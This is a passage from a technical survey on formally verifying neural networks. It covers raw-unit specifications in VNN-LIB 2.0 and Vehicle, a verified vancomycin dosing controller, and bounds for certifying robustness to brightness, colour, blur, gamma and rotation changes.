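| φ5 | timeout → timeout | holds, 4 s → holds, 5 s | holds, 93 s → false counterexample |
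| φ6 | holds, 156 s → timeout | holds, 7 s → crash | holds, 566 s → timeout |
| φ7 | timeout → timeout | counterexample, 119 s → crash | timeout → timeout |
| φ8 | timeout → timeout | counterexample, 4 s → counterexample, 4 s | counterexample, 8 s → timeout |
| φ9 | holds, 61 s → timeout | holds, 6 s → holds, 9 s | holds, 222 s → false counterexample |
| φ10 | holds, 13 s → timeout | holds, 4 s → holds, 5 s | false counterexample → false counterexample |

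Plain Marabou settled seven of the normalized versions but rejected every raw version because of its Concat operator. maraboupy gave no correct answers on the raw versions. The added arithmetic can't have caused its error on φ10, since it made the same error on the normalized version. Alberti and colleagues suspect a numerical problem there, because maraboupy warned of degraded floating-point arithmetic and CAISAR writes its specifications in double precision while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision.

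The nnenum results are the most encouraging. When nnenum didn't crash, it took at most three seconds longer, so the extra arithmetic doesn't in itself make these properties hard to verify. Alberti and colleagues did not run the obvious control of verifying the same properties with the normalization multiplied into the first layer, which would show how much of PyRAT's slowdown comes from the form of the added nodes.

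False counterexamples are at least easy to catch. A user can run the reported input through the graph and check the score, as Ladner and colleagues did for every counterexample in the 2026 competition. Under their rules, a counterexample whose output missed the stated limit by up to 0.0001 still earned points, though it couldn't overrule another tool's proof. A change of units can affect such a check. On the normalized ACAS Xu score, the tolerance corresponds to 0.037 raw points. If it were applied to the raw score instead, it would be smaller than the spacing of single-precision numbers near 1,500, about 0.00012.

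### Leaving the model file alone

Vehicle leaves the network file unchanged, while CAISAR writes a new one, so Roy and colleagues' objection to merged model files applies to CAISAR. They were criticizing the practice of merging several networks, or several copies of one network, to get around a query format that allowed only one. They add that merging stops a verifier from sharing bounds between copies, but this doesn't apply to normalization, which adds layers to a single network.

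A tool that rewrites the graph could introduce errors into the original network as well as the layers it adds, so someone has to check that the new graph gives the same results as the deployed system.

The habit persists because the old format left little choice. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the permitted output of an aircraft taxiing controller depends on its input. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the input to the output, so that a query about outputs could include both the input and the output. The designers of a power-grid benchmark put trigonometric formulas into the network because the format had no sine or cosine.

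VNN-LIB 2.0 offers three ways to avoid some of this. The simplest is to use arithmetic inside the query. An engineer can write the output condition of φ1 as 373.94992 · Y + 7.51888 > 1,500, where Y is the network's score, so that the 1,500 stays visible. The language has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no division, which is enough because undoing a normalization needs only multiplication and addition. However, a query can't declare a variable for a raw value that isn't an input of some network. Arithmetic alone therefore works only where the raw values can be computed from the network's inputs, the same condition that limits Vehicle's equation solving.

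The second way is to declare the preprocessing as a network of its own. For φ1, such a query might contain these lines:

```
(declare-network prep
  (declare-input R real [5])
  (declare-output N real [5]))
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))
(assert (== X[0] N[0]))
(assert (>= R[0] 55947.691))
```

Here R holds the raw measurements, with distance first, and the type `real` lets the verifier treat all numbers as exact. The first assertion connects the normalized distance to the network's input, and four more like it would connect the other values. The `acas` file can then be the deployed network, and `prep` may discard information because it doesn't have to be inverted. But `prep` also needs an ONNX file, and deployed preprocessing is usually ordinary code, so the verified preprocessing, rather than the verified network, now differs from what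 is deployed.

Third, a query can name an intermediate result inside a model, which helps when the deployed graph already contains the preprocessing. Suppose an earlier proof covers the network alone for all normalized inputs in a box X. A new query can declare the normalized array as a hidden variable and check whether any raw input in R puts it outside X. If none does, the earlier proof covers every raw input in R, with no need to verify the network again. However, the query refers to the intermediate result by its name in the ONNX file, so exporting the model again may break the query. Ordinary inputs and outputs don't have this problem, because VNN-LIB 2.0 matches them by order.

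A query can also mark two declared networks as the same file (`equal-to`) or as networks with the same structure but different weights (`isomorphic-to`), which lets the verifier reuse bounds. An engineer could use this to compare two versions of a preprocessing step by sending the same raw input through both and checking whether the network's two outputs can differ by more than a set amount.

Support for VNN-LIB 2.0 is growing but uneven. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and tools that met an unfamiliar construct could fall back on the old format. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track, including two new ones based on ACAS Xu, existed only in the new format. Six of the thirteen tools appear in that track's ranking.

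### A raw-unit property inside a larger proof

The drug-dosing study *Vancomycert* expresses a property in raw units throughout all three parts of the proof scheme. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. A small network chooses a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

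The Vehicle specification gives the inputs in clinical units, with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, ages from 18 to 89, and weights from 50 to 100 kg. It loads the normalization means and standard deviations from files, and a clinician can read the conditions without knowing about them. The property requires that the current concentration c plus the highest concentration that the new dose alone will cause not exceed C_safe.

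That peak depends on exponentials of the patient's absorption and elimination rates, and Vehicle can't express exponentials. For a given patient, though, the rates are constant, so the peak is a fixed number times the dose and the property is linear in the network's output. The user supplies upper and lower approximations of the exponentials, and the specification combines them so that the predicted peak is never too low.

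A proof in the proof assistant Rocq covers the unlimited time span by induction on the number of doses. The interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, so when the network chooses a new dose, the contribution of every earlier dose is already falling and their total will not rise above its current value c. The network verifier shows, without modelling time, that c plus the new peak is within C_safe. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

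Linking the tools forced one awkward change to the property. The negation of "at most C_safe" is "greater than C_safe", but Marabou doesn't support strict inequalities. Searching for "at least C_safe" instead would flag a patient exactly at the limit who receives no drug, even though that case is harmless. *Vancomycert* calls this replacement unsound, but it can only produce false counterexamples, not false proofs. The final specification therefore requires the concentration to stay strictly below the limit, which is impossible for a patient who is already at it. So it treats patients above 99 percent of C_safe separately and requires their dose to be smaller than a tiny amount that counts as zero.

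The theorem depends on its model of the body as well as on the network. Its total includes only the doses that the network has given. Any vancomycin already in a patient's blood at the start of treatment affects the first decision but isn't included in the later total, so the patient's real concentration could be higher than the theorem's.

Rocq also accepts Vehicle's result as an axiom, without a proof that it can check. In the older connection to the proof assistant Agda, Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file with the result, and the larger proof fails if the file changes, for instance after retraining. The fingerprint does not protect against the hospital's software normalizing the measurements differently from the specification.

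## Brightness, contrast and color changes as parameters

The query for a lighting change is the same as the earlier rotation query, except that one or two numbers, such as the size of a brightness shift, replace the angle.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) represents the image change as an extra layer in front of the network, called a semantic perturbation layer. Its tool, Semantify-NN, builds a new layer for each image, with the original pixel values as constants. The layer takes the transformation parameters as inputs and outputs the pixels of the altered image. The extended network therefore has one or two inputs instead of thousands, and an ordinary verifier can search over a range of brightness shifts as it would over a range of pixel values.

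*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and colleagues, 2018) had already encoded lighting changes and a digit classifier together as one mixed-integer linear program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers). Semantify-NN writes the changes as network operations instead, so it doesn't depend on one kind of solver.

### Brightness and contrast

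Let x be a pixel value between 0 and 1, c a change in contrast, and b a brightness shift. The altered pixel is

g(x, b, c) = min(1, max(0, (1 + c)x + b)).

Since x is a constant, the expression inside the clip is linear in the parameters: c has weight x, b has weight 1, and the bias is x. Two ReLUs perform the clip, so the whole layer is exact. (Some software changes contrast around the average brightness of the image instead of around black. That average is also a constant for a fixed image, so the layer stays linear before the clip.)

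Consider an image with two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8, and a classifier that is right whenever the second exceeds the first by more than 0.5. A brightness shift b between -0.1 and 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.2 + b and 0.8 + b, so their difference stays at 0.6. The smallest box containing the shifted images allows [0.1, 0.3] for the first pixel and [0.7, 0.9] for the second, so within the box the difference ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. A verifier working on this box will report the counterexample (0.3, 0.7), which no brightness shift produces. If the shift is instead encoded as a layer in front of the classifier, linear bounds express both pixels in terms of b, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the proof succeeds.

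The two methods also differ in the largest shift they can prove safe. For shifts of up to b, the box guarantees a difference of at least 0.6 − 2b, which is above 0.5 only if b is below 0.05. The true difference stays at 0.6 until the shift reaches 0.2, when one pixel clips to black or white. Beyond that, the difference is 0.8 − b, so the classifier is right for every shift below 0.3. Linear bounds through the layer prove this for the entire range, including the part with clipping.

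Interval bounds can also succeed once the parameter is in the graph, because the verifier can split the parameter's range. If it cuts the range from −0.1 to 0.1 into three equal pieces, each pixel varies by 0.067 within a piece, and the difference is at least 0.53. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) combine simple bounds with many small pieces in this way. Their method is fast enough on a graphics processor to run during training, which makes the resulting networks easier to certify. They mainly test geometric changes such as rotation, but they point out that the training method needs only an interval for each pixel and so also suits blur and color changes.

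### Hue, saturation and lightness

Color changes are easier to describe using hue, saturation and lightness than using red, green and blue. Hue is a position on the color wheel, saturation is the vividness of the color, and lightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Mohapatra and colleagues measure hue from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60 degrees, with red at 0, green at 2 and blue at 4.

A hue shift adds the same amount to the hue of every pixel. If h is the new hue of a pixel with lightness l and saturation s, its new red value is m + d·φ_R(h), where d = (1 − |2l − 1|)s and m = l − d/2. Green and blue have the same form. Both d and m are constants, since a hue shift doesn't affect lightness or saturation. The three φ functions rise and fall between 0 and 1 in straight segments, so ReLUs reproduce them exactly:

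φ_R(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)
φ_G(h) = ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 3) + ReLU(h − 4)
φ_B(h) = ReLU(h − 2) − ReLU(h − 3) − ReLU(h − 5) + ReLU(h − 6)

For example, a light brown pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 has a hue of 0.5, with d = 0.6 and m = 0.2. A shift of one unit moves the hue to 1.5, where the three functions equal 0.5, 1 and 0. The new pixel is (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), a yellowish green.

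These formulas hold only for h between 0 and 6. Beyond 6 the color wheel starts again at red, and φ_G needs another term, ReLU(h − 6). Without it, a pixel that should turn from red to orange stays red. Pixels with different hues reach h = 6 at different shifts, so an implementation has to extend the formulas or split the range.

Saturation needs only a clip. Each channel keeps its direction from the gray value l, and its distance from l changes in proportion to the new saturation. (A gray pixel has no direction, so it needs a separate rule.) For lightness, the gray value itself moves to a new value l′, and the distance from it changes in proportion to 1 − |2l′ − 1|, which is 0 at black and white and 1 halfway between. For l′ between 0 and 1, this function equals

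ReLU(2l′) − 2·ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2).

The ReLU version printed by Mohapatra and colleagues has the wrong signs. It gives |2l′ − 1| instead, so a fully darkened colored pixel would not become black. The error may be only in the paper's text. A verifier can't detect such a mistake, but comparing the layer's output with that of ordinary image software at a few settings would catch it.

### Certified color ranges in 2019

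Mohapatra and colleagues compared their layers with pixel boxes on classifiers for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and German traffic signs. For 200 test images, they looked for the largest parameter change the verifier could prove harmless. Each proof excluded one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier than excluding all of them. They also searched a grid of parameter values for misclassifications, which gives an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

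The table shows the averages for two of the networks. The pixel box, which has a separate range for each pixel, is the better of the two tried.

| Network | Change | Pixel box | Layer | Layer with splitting | Smallest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Hue | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| | Saturation | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| | Lightness | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
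| Traffic signs, fully connected | Hue | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| | Saturation | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| | Lightness | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The CIFAR-10 network can be proved robust to hue shifts of less than 3 degrees with the box, about 24 degrees with the layer, and about 108 degrees with the layer and splitting, which is close to the first failures at 118 degrees. The gap between the proofs and the first failures was wider for a six-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 network, where the proofs reached 0.974 and the first failures appeared at 1.456. The networks are small by current standards, and the CIFAR-10 ones classify only 60 to 70 percent of test images correctly, so the ratios between the columns are more informative than the ranges.

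Mohapatra and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why splitting helps so much. If a verifier based on linear bounds verifies a set of images in a single pass, it has also verified every weighted average of those images. For example, suppose a hue range turns a red sign, (1, 0, 0), into a cyan one, (0, 1, 1). Their average is gray, which no hue shift of a red sign can produce, but a single-pass proof would have to cover it. Splitting the range into small pieces keeps the averages close to real hue shifts. Brightness and contrast changes don't have this problem before clipping, because the average of two such changes to an image is also a brightness and contrast change.

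The computation required for splitting grows in proportion to the number of pieces. A few pieces were enough for the color changes, but the rotation layer in the same paper needed far more.

### When the pixels vary too

The contrast layer is linear only because the image is fixed. If the pixel x can also vary, the layer has to multiply two unknowns. Let a = 1 + c be the contrast factor, with a between a₁ and a₂ and x between x₁ and x₂. The standard linear bounds on the product, known as McCormick bounds, come from multiplying distances that can't be negative. For instance, (a − a₁)(x − x₁) ≥ 0 rearranges to the first of these:

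ax ≥ a₁x + x₁a − a₁x₁
ax ≥ a₂x + x₂a − a₂x₂
ax ≤ a₂x + x₁a − a₂x₁
ax ≤ a₁x + x₂a − a₁x₂

The bounds are exact when either factor is at an end of its range. Each bound's error is largest when both factors are at their midpoints, where it equals (a₂ − a₁)(x₂ − x₁)/4.

Suppose the two-pixel image first becomes brighter or darker by up to 0.1, and its contrast then changes by a factor a between 0.9 and 1.1. The true difference between the pixels is 0.6a, which is at least 0.54, so the classifier is still right. A linear bound on the product of a and a brightened pixel can be off by 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. Verifiers that propagate linear bounds usually keep one lower and one upper bound for each product. This example needs a lower bound for the bright pixel and an upper bound for the dark one, and there are two candidates for each. Of the four possible pairs,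 one proves a difference of 0.54, while the other three prove only 0.50, which isn't enough to show that the classifier is right.

A verifier that solves linear programs can use all four inequalities together, but a 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 products and would need about 600,000 inequalities. Splitting the range of the contrast factor takes less computation, because all the pixels share that factor and halving its range halves every gap.

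The product is often avoidable. If contrast is applied before brightness, as in the formula for g, the contrast factor multiplies only constants. A verifier can also avoid the product when the raw pixels have independent noise. If each pixel varies by up to ε before the contrast change, it varies by up to 1.1ε afterwards, so the verifier can add noise of that size after the contrast layer instead. This makes the set of images slightly too large but keeps the layer linear.

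A combination of rotation and contrast is harder. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, compute each pixel by rotating the image, interpolating, and then multiplying by a contrast factor. The interpolated value depends on the angle in a complicated way, so they bound the whole calculation instead of the product alone. Some solvers can also handle products exactly. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) does this with mixed-integer bilinear programs and attributes its higher certified accuracy to avoiding loose convex bounds. However, it addresses training on perturbed data, and these programs are generally much harder to solve than linear ones.

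### Blur with a strength parameter

A blur whose only parameter is its kernel size can be checked exhaustively, without a verifier. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the size of a square averaging kernel is a whole number no larger than the image. A 32 by 32 image therefore has only 31 blurred versions, for sizes from 2 to 32, and the network can be run on all of them.

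For a continuous range of strengths, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, make the kernel a linear function of a strength parameter. They do this for box blur, camera shake and sharpening. In the simplest version, z runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full effect, and the altered image is

(1 − z)x + z(K∗x) = x + z(K∗x − x),

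where K∗x is the image after convolution with the full-strength kernel K. Both x and K∗x are fixed images that the user can compute in advance, so the layer is linear and exact. In a row of pixels 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, a horizontal blur over three pixels changes the middle value to 0.4 at full strength, and to 0.8 − 0.4z in general. The kernel's weights always add up to 1, so the blur doesn't brighten or darken the picture as a whole.

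An image with motion blur at half strength is a blend of the sharp picture and the blurred one, which differs from what a camera records when it moves half as far. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) uses all blends, or weighted averages, of several altered images to model changes in brightness, contrast and weather, as well as motion blur and dust on the lens. According to the paper, the method doesn't capture changes of viewpoint. For the other effects, the proof covers every blend of the chosen images, but intermediate weather, for example, may not look like a blend.

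In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2025), Duong, Le and Nguyen tested the blending layer on three image classifiers, with motion blur at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Each row of the table covers 540 problems, each with a 30-second limit.

| Blur strength | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| Up to 100% | 202 | 294 | 44 |

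They also gave the verifier pixel boxes for the same 1,620 problems. It proved none of them and returned a counterexample for each, but no counterexample came from an actual blur. They computed each pixel's range from the smallest and largest kernel values, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to boxes. For a fixed image, the tightest range is the interval between the pixel's original value and its fully blurred value. They acknowledge that their intervals may not be the tightest possible.

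The results also show that a single parameter changes which search strategy works best. With the blur layer in front, α,β-CROWN settled 77 to 81 percent of the problems by splitting the input, but only 65 to 70 percent by splitting neurons, the usual choice for image networks. NeuralSAT, a verifier that chooses between the two strategies automatically, settled 95 to 96 percent.

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, replace the single strength with a separate variable for each kernel entry, so that one query can cover every blur direction between, say, 0 and 45 degrees. They can also add independent noise to each pixel. For horizontal motion blur, with 300 problems and α,β-CROWN as the verifier, the results were:

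- blending with a single strength: 169 proofs and 73 counterexamples;
- separate kernel entries: 135 proofs and 120 counterexamples;
- separate entries plus noise of up to 0.04 on every pixel: 50 proofs and 206 counterexamples.

Duong and colleagues conclude that networks which seem robust to one change can be fragile under a combination. But combining changes enlarges the set of images, which can only add counterexamples, and some of the added images aren't blurs. Their kernel for angles from 0 to 45 degrees has eleven entries that vary independently between 0 and 1/5, so their sum can range from 0, which gives a black picture, to 2.2, which gives one more than twice as bright as the original. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* warns that independent kernel entries may produce spurious counterexamples because nothing keeps their sum at 1. In one of their comparisons,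 Duong and colleagues count only counterexamples that a perceptual similarity measure rates as close to the original. A more direct remedy would be to define the central entry as 1 minus the sum of the others, which keeps the layer linear, and to constrain it to be nonnegative.

The order of blur and noise matters for the same reason as the order of brightness and contrast. If the noise is added after the blur, the layer stays linear. If the noise comes first, the blur multiplies each noise variable by the unknown kernel entries, and the verifier has to bound those products. Duong and colleagues say that the final network has the same form either way, but in their formula for noise before blur, the layer's weights depend on the noise. For a shaking camera, adding sensor noise after the blur is also more realistic, since the blur happens before the sensor reads out the image.

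### Gamma correction

Gamma correction raises every pixel value to a power γ. Values of γ below 1 brighten the midtones and values above 1 darken them, while black and white stay the same. For a fixed pixel x above 0, the result is exp(γ ln x), so the layer multiplies γ by a constant for each pixel and then applies an exponential. A verifier can bound the exponential but cannot express it exactly with ReLUs.

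The exponential function curves upwards, so a straight line between its endpoints is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. For a pixel of 0.25 and γ between 0.5 and 2, the upper bound at γ = 1 is 0.354, about 27 brightness steps too high. If γ only ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, the bound is 0.2524, less than one step too high. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the range's width, so splitting the range works well for this single parameter.

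Published certificates for gamma correction tend to be statistical. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021), for example, multiplies γ by random factors. This suits gamma correction because applying γ₁ and then γ₂ has the same effect as applying γ₁γ₂ once.

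## Rotation, translation and scaling: bounding each operation

Rotation, translation and scaling move the picture across the pixel grid, whereas brightness and color changes leave every pixel in place. As the parameter of the movement varies, a new pixel depends on different old pixels. Software works backwards from each position in the new image, finding the point of the original that moves there and averaging the pixels around that point.

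### One pixel of a rotated image

Measure positions from the center of the image, with u counting pixels to the right and v counting upwards. If the picture turns counterclockwise by an angle φ, the pixel at (u, v) takes its value from the source point

u′ = u cos φ + v sin φ
v′ = v cos φ − u sin φ.

Yang and colleagues give similar formulas for other changes. The source point is (u − s, v − t) for a translation by (s, t), (u/(1 + λ), v/(1 + λ)) for scaling by a factor of 1 + λ, and (u − γv, v) for a horizontal shear of strength γ.

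The source point usually falls between pixel centers. As in resizing, bilinear interpolation adds up, over all pixels p(k, l) of the original image,

p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − l|).

Each original pixel has a column weight and a row weight, and their product is nonzero only for the four pixels at the corners of the grid cell containing the source point.

A dark picture has value 0.2 everywhere except in row 4, which is a bright line with value 0.8. After a rotation by 3 degrees, the pixel at (12, 5) has its source at (12.245, 4.365). The two pixels in row 5 get weights of 0.2756 and 0.0895, and the two in row 4 get 0.4792 and 0.1557. The pixel's new value is 0.2 · 0.3651 + 0.8 · 0.6349 = 0.58.

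As the angle grows, the source point moves down towards the bright line and the pixel brightens by about 0.13 per degree. At 4.7 degrees the source point reaches row 4 and enters the next cell, where the pixel mixes rows 4 and 3. The pixel then darkens at the same rate, reaching 0.63 at 6 degrees. Balunović, Baader and colleagues point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that the value is continuous everywhere but smooth only inside a cell. At an angle of zero, every source point lies exactly on a pixel center, where four cells meet, so a range such as ±10 degrees has a possible kink in the middle for almost every pixel.

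A horizontal shear is simpler, because v′ stays a whole number and each new pixel mixes only two neighbors in one row. Each pixel's value is piecewise linear in γ, and ReLUs can express it exactly, since max(0, 1 − |t|) = ReLU(t + 1) − 2·ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1). Rotation and scaling multiply two weights that both change, so ReLUs can only approximate their product.

### Where the bounds loosen

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, were the first to prove a network robust to rotations with interpolation. They even allowed noise on the pixels before the rotation. The simplest way to enclose the rotated images is to apply interval bounds to each operation in turn: sine and cosine, then the coordinates, the weights, and the pixel value. For the example pixel and angles between 2 and 4 degrees, this gives:

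| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| cos φ | [0.9976, 0.9994] | the same |
| sin φ | [0.0349, 0.0698] | the same |
| u′ | [12.145, 12.341] | [12.167, 12.320] |
| v′ | [4.151, 4.578] | the same |
| Sum of the four weights | [0.46, 1.71] | exactly 1 |
| Pixel value | [0.30, 0.95] | [0.45, 0.71] |

The intervals first lose precision in u′, whose lower bound combines the cosine of 4 degrees with the sine of 2 degrees, although both come from the same angle. The two coordinates also share that angle, so the true source points form a short arc, while the intervals allow any point in a rectangle.

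Most of the loss of precision comes from the weights. As the source point moves down, row 4 gains exactly as much weight as row 5 loses, but the intervals allow both weights to be high or both to be low. Even in a uniform gray area with value 0.5, where rotation changes nothing, the bounds on the pixel would be [0.23, 0.85].

The error also depends on brightness, because each weight's error is multiplied by a pixel value, so it is zero in black areas and largest in white ones. Since the weights add up to 1, a verifier could subtract 0.5 from every pixel, interpolate, and add 0.5 back. That would narrow the example's bounds to [0.39, 0.77] and make them exact for the gray area.

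A wider range of angles gives much looser bounds. Between 0 and 6 degrees, the source point passes through two cells, and the same calculation bounds the pixel between 0 and a number above 1, a range that includes every possible pixel value.

Linear bounds for each operation preserve the dependence on the shared angle. They are tight while the source point stays inside one cell, as it does between 2 and 4 degrees, where the bounds on each product of two weights are off by at most about 0.02. When the source point crosses into another cell, the bounds must also enclose the kink in each weight, so the bounds on the products are computed from weight bounds that are already loose.

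Balunović and colleagues built such linear rules for addition and multiplication and tested them on MNIST handwritten digits. The rules proved 14 percent of the images robust to translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, 23 percent robust to scaling by up to 4 percent, and 12 percent robust to shearing by up to 10 percent. Interval bounds proved none in any of the three tests. However, the networks may still be robust on images where interval bounds fail to prove it. In another test, with translations of up to two pixels in each direction, interval bounds again proved no images robust, but trying 100 random translations per image produced a misclassification for only 1 percent of the images.

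### Splitting in Semantify-NN

Singh and colleagues found that enclosing all the rotated images at once was too imprecise, so they divided the range of angles and verified each piece. Narrower pieces give proportionally narrower interval bounds. For the example pixel, the bounds span about 0.33 per degree, so a piece a tenth of a degree wide gives bounds that span 0.033, or about eight brightness steps.

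Semantify-NN has a layer for rotation as well as for color changes. The layer takes the angle as input and treats the weight of each old pixel in each new pixel as an activation function of that angle. This function is zero for most angles and rises to as much as 1 over a short interval. A linear upper bound has to pass above the peak while a linear lower bound stays near or below zero, so the two bounds are far apart. Mohapatra and colleagues report that good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would require splitting the range of angles into about 40,000 pieces, which they considered infeasible.

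They therefore split in two ways. Explicit splitting verifies each piece separately. Implicit splitting computes the range of every neuron for each piece, merges these ranges, and uses the result to build one set of linear bounds for the network. This needs only one full verification pass, but that pass must also cover averages of the altered images, as with hue shifts. They show two rotated versions of a 3 whose average looks like an 8, so no single pass should be able to prove that both are a 3.

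The final method cut the range into intervals of half a degree, each with 100 implicit pieces. The table gives the average angle, in degrees, up to which it excluded one randomly chosen wrong class:

| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit pieces | Both kinds of splitting | Smallest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
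| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

Without splitting, the CIFAR-10 proofs cover rotations of less than a hundredth of a degree. Even with both kinds of splitting, they reach only about a third of the angle at which the first failures appear, whereas the proofs for traffic signs extend almost to the first failures.

The layer also uses an unusual interpolation that weights each pixel by max(0, 1 − d), where d is its straight-line distance from the source point, and divides by the sum of the weights. For the example pixel at 3 degrees, this gives 0.61 instead of 0.58, a difference of more than seven brightness steps. A proof for one interpolation method may not hold for images rotated by software that uses the other.

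Mohapatra and colleagues considered only translations by whole pixels. A small image has so few of these that a program can run the network on each one.

### Cheap interval bounds on a graphics processor

The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which Yang and colleagues published in 2022, accepts loose bounds and makes them so cheap that it can check a very large number of pieces. Earlier programs worked out which old pixels could contribute to each new one. The answer differs from pixel to pixel, which makes the work hard to run in parallel. FGV applies the same formula to every pair of old and new pixels instead:

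1. It computes an interval for the source point of every new pixel.
2. It computes an interval for the weight of every old pixel in every new one. Typically more than 99 percent of these weights are zero.
3. It keeps only the nonzero weights, along with their positions and the number that belong to each new pixel.
4. It multiplies them by the old pixel values and adds up the products for each new pixel.

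The first three steps depend only on the transformation and the image size, so FGV performs them once for each piece of the parameter range and reuses the weights for every image and color channel.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a 3 by 3 image scaled up or down by at most 2 percent. The upper left pixel's old value, 0.55, gets a weight between 0.96 and 1 in its new value. Its two direct neighbors get weights of at most 0.02 each, and its diagonal neighbor gets at most 0.0004. The bounds on the new value are [0.53, 0.57]. The upper bound is higher than all four old values, although a true weighted mean could never exceed the largest of them.

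Semantify-NN's program took 33 seconds to bound a rotation for a batch of 256 MNIST images, while FGV took 0.003 seconds. FGV still needed only 0.25 seconds on an ordinary processor, working on one image at a time, so much of the gain comes from the algorithm itself. FGV then propagates the pixel intervals through the network with plain interval bounds.

In these experiments, normalization comes after the rotation, directly before the first network layer, so the corners that the rotation leaves empty are black, as in a raw picture. To fill the corners differently, a user can extend the image before rotating it and crop it afterwards.

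### What splitting costs

Cohen and colleagues report that FGV uses steps of 0.0002 degrees for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way on CIFAR-10. The range spans 20 degrees, so each image requires 20 / 0.0002 = 100,000 checks, which they measured as taking 1.04 seconds in total.

Within such a piece, the average pixel can vary by only about a seventieth of a brightness step. The pieces must be this small because each becomes a box with 3,072 independent pixel ranges, and interval bounds on the network then widen from layer to layer. The true images in a piece form a short curve inside that box.

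MNIST needed far fewer pieces. Quarter-degree steps were enough to cover rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, which takes 240 checks.

With several parameters, the numbers multiply. Translations of up to two pixels in each direction, in steps of 0.05, take 80 × 80 = 6,400 checks. A combination of shear, rotation and scaling, each of up to 2 percent or 2 degrees, took 16 × 64 × 16 = 16,384. (It also included slight changes in contrast and brightness, which needed no splitting.)

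If two parameters each needed 100,000 steps, one image would require 10 billion checks, which would take more than a day at the measured speed. When Yang and colleagues combined rotation with shear on CIFAR-10, they reduced the rotation to 2 degrees and used much coarser pieces, with an average pixel range 84 times as wide as in the 10-degree test.

### Training a network to suit the bounds

In certified geometric training (CGT), Yang and colleagues ran FGV during training, so that networks learned to give correct answers even under its loose bounds. Ideally, each training step would check every piece of the parameter range, but that was too slow. They drew a random parameter value θ for each batch of images and minimized

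κ · ℓ(f(x_θ), y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(f̂(X_θ), y).

Here x_θ is the transformed image, y is its correct class, and ℓ is the usual training penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer. X_θ is the box of pixel intervals for a small piece of the range around θ. The function f̂ returns the worst-case scores that interval bounds allow, which are the lowest for the correct class and the highest for every other class. The number κ balances ordinary accuracy against provable robustness. It started at 1 and fell to 0.5 while the pieces grew from zero to full size.

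They compared CGT with three existing training methods and verified all the networks with FGV. Each pair of numbers below gives the clean accuracy (the percentage of unaltered test images that the network classified correctly), then the certified accuracy.

| Training method | MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels | CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly transformed images | 99.4 / 0 | 83.7 / 0.04 |
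| The same, with adversarial pixel noise | 99.4 / 0 | 76.7 / 38.8 |
| The same, with interval bounds on pixel noise | 98.5 / 82.6 | 62.2 / 46.4 |
| CGT | 99.2 / 89.8 | 80.5 / 63.2 |

On CIFAR-10, CGT raised certified accuracy from almost zero to 63.2 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with training on random rotations alone. It also had higher clean and certified accuracy than interval training on pixel noise, which gives every pixel the same range. CGT gives each pixel a range that reflects how much rotation can change it.

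The size of the training pieces controlled the tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy. For rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, the smallest pieces gave 73.5 percent clean and 45.6 percent certified accuracy. Larger pieces raised certified accuracy to 51.7 percent but lowered clean accuracy to 69.8 percent. Both figures fell with the largest pieces.

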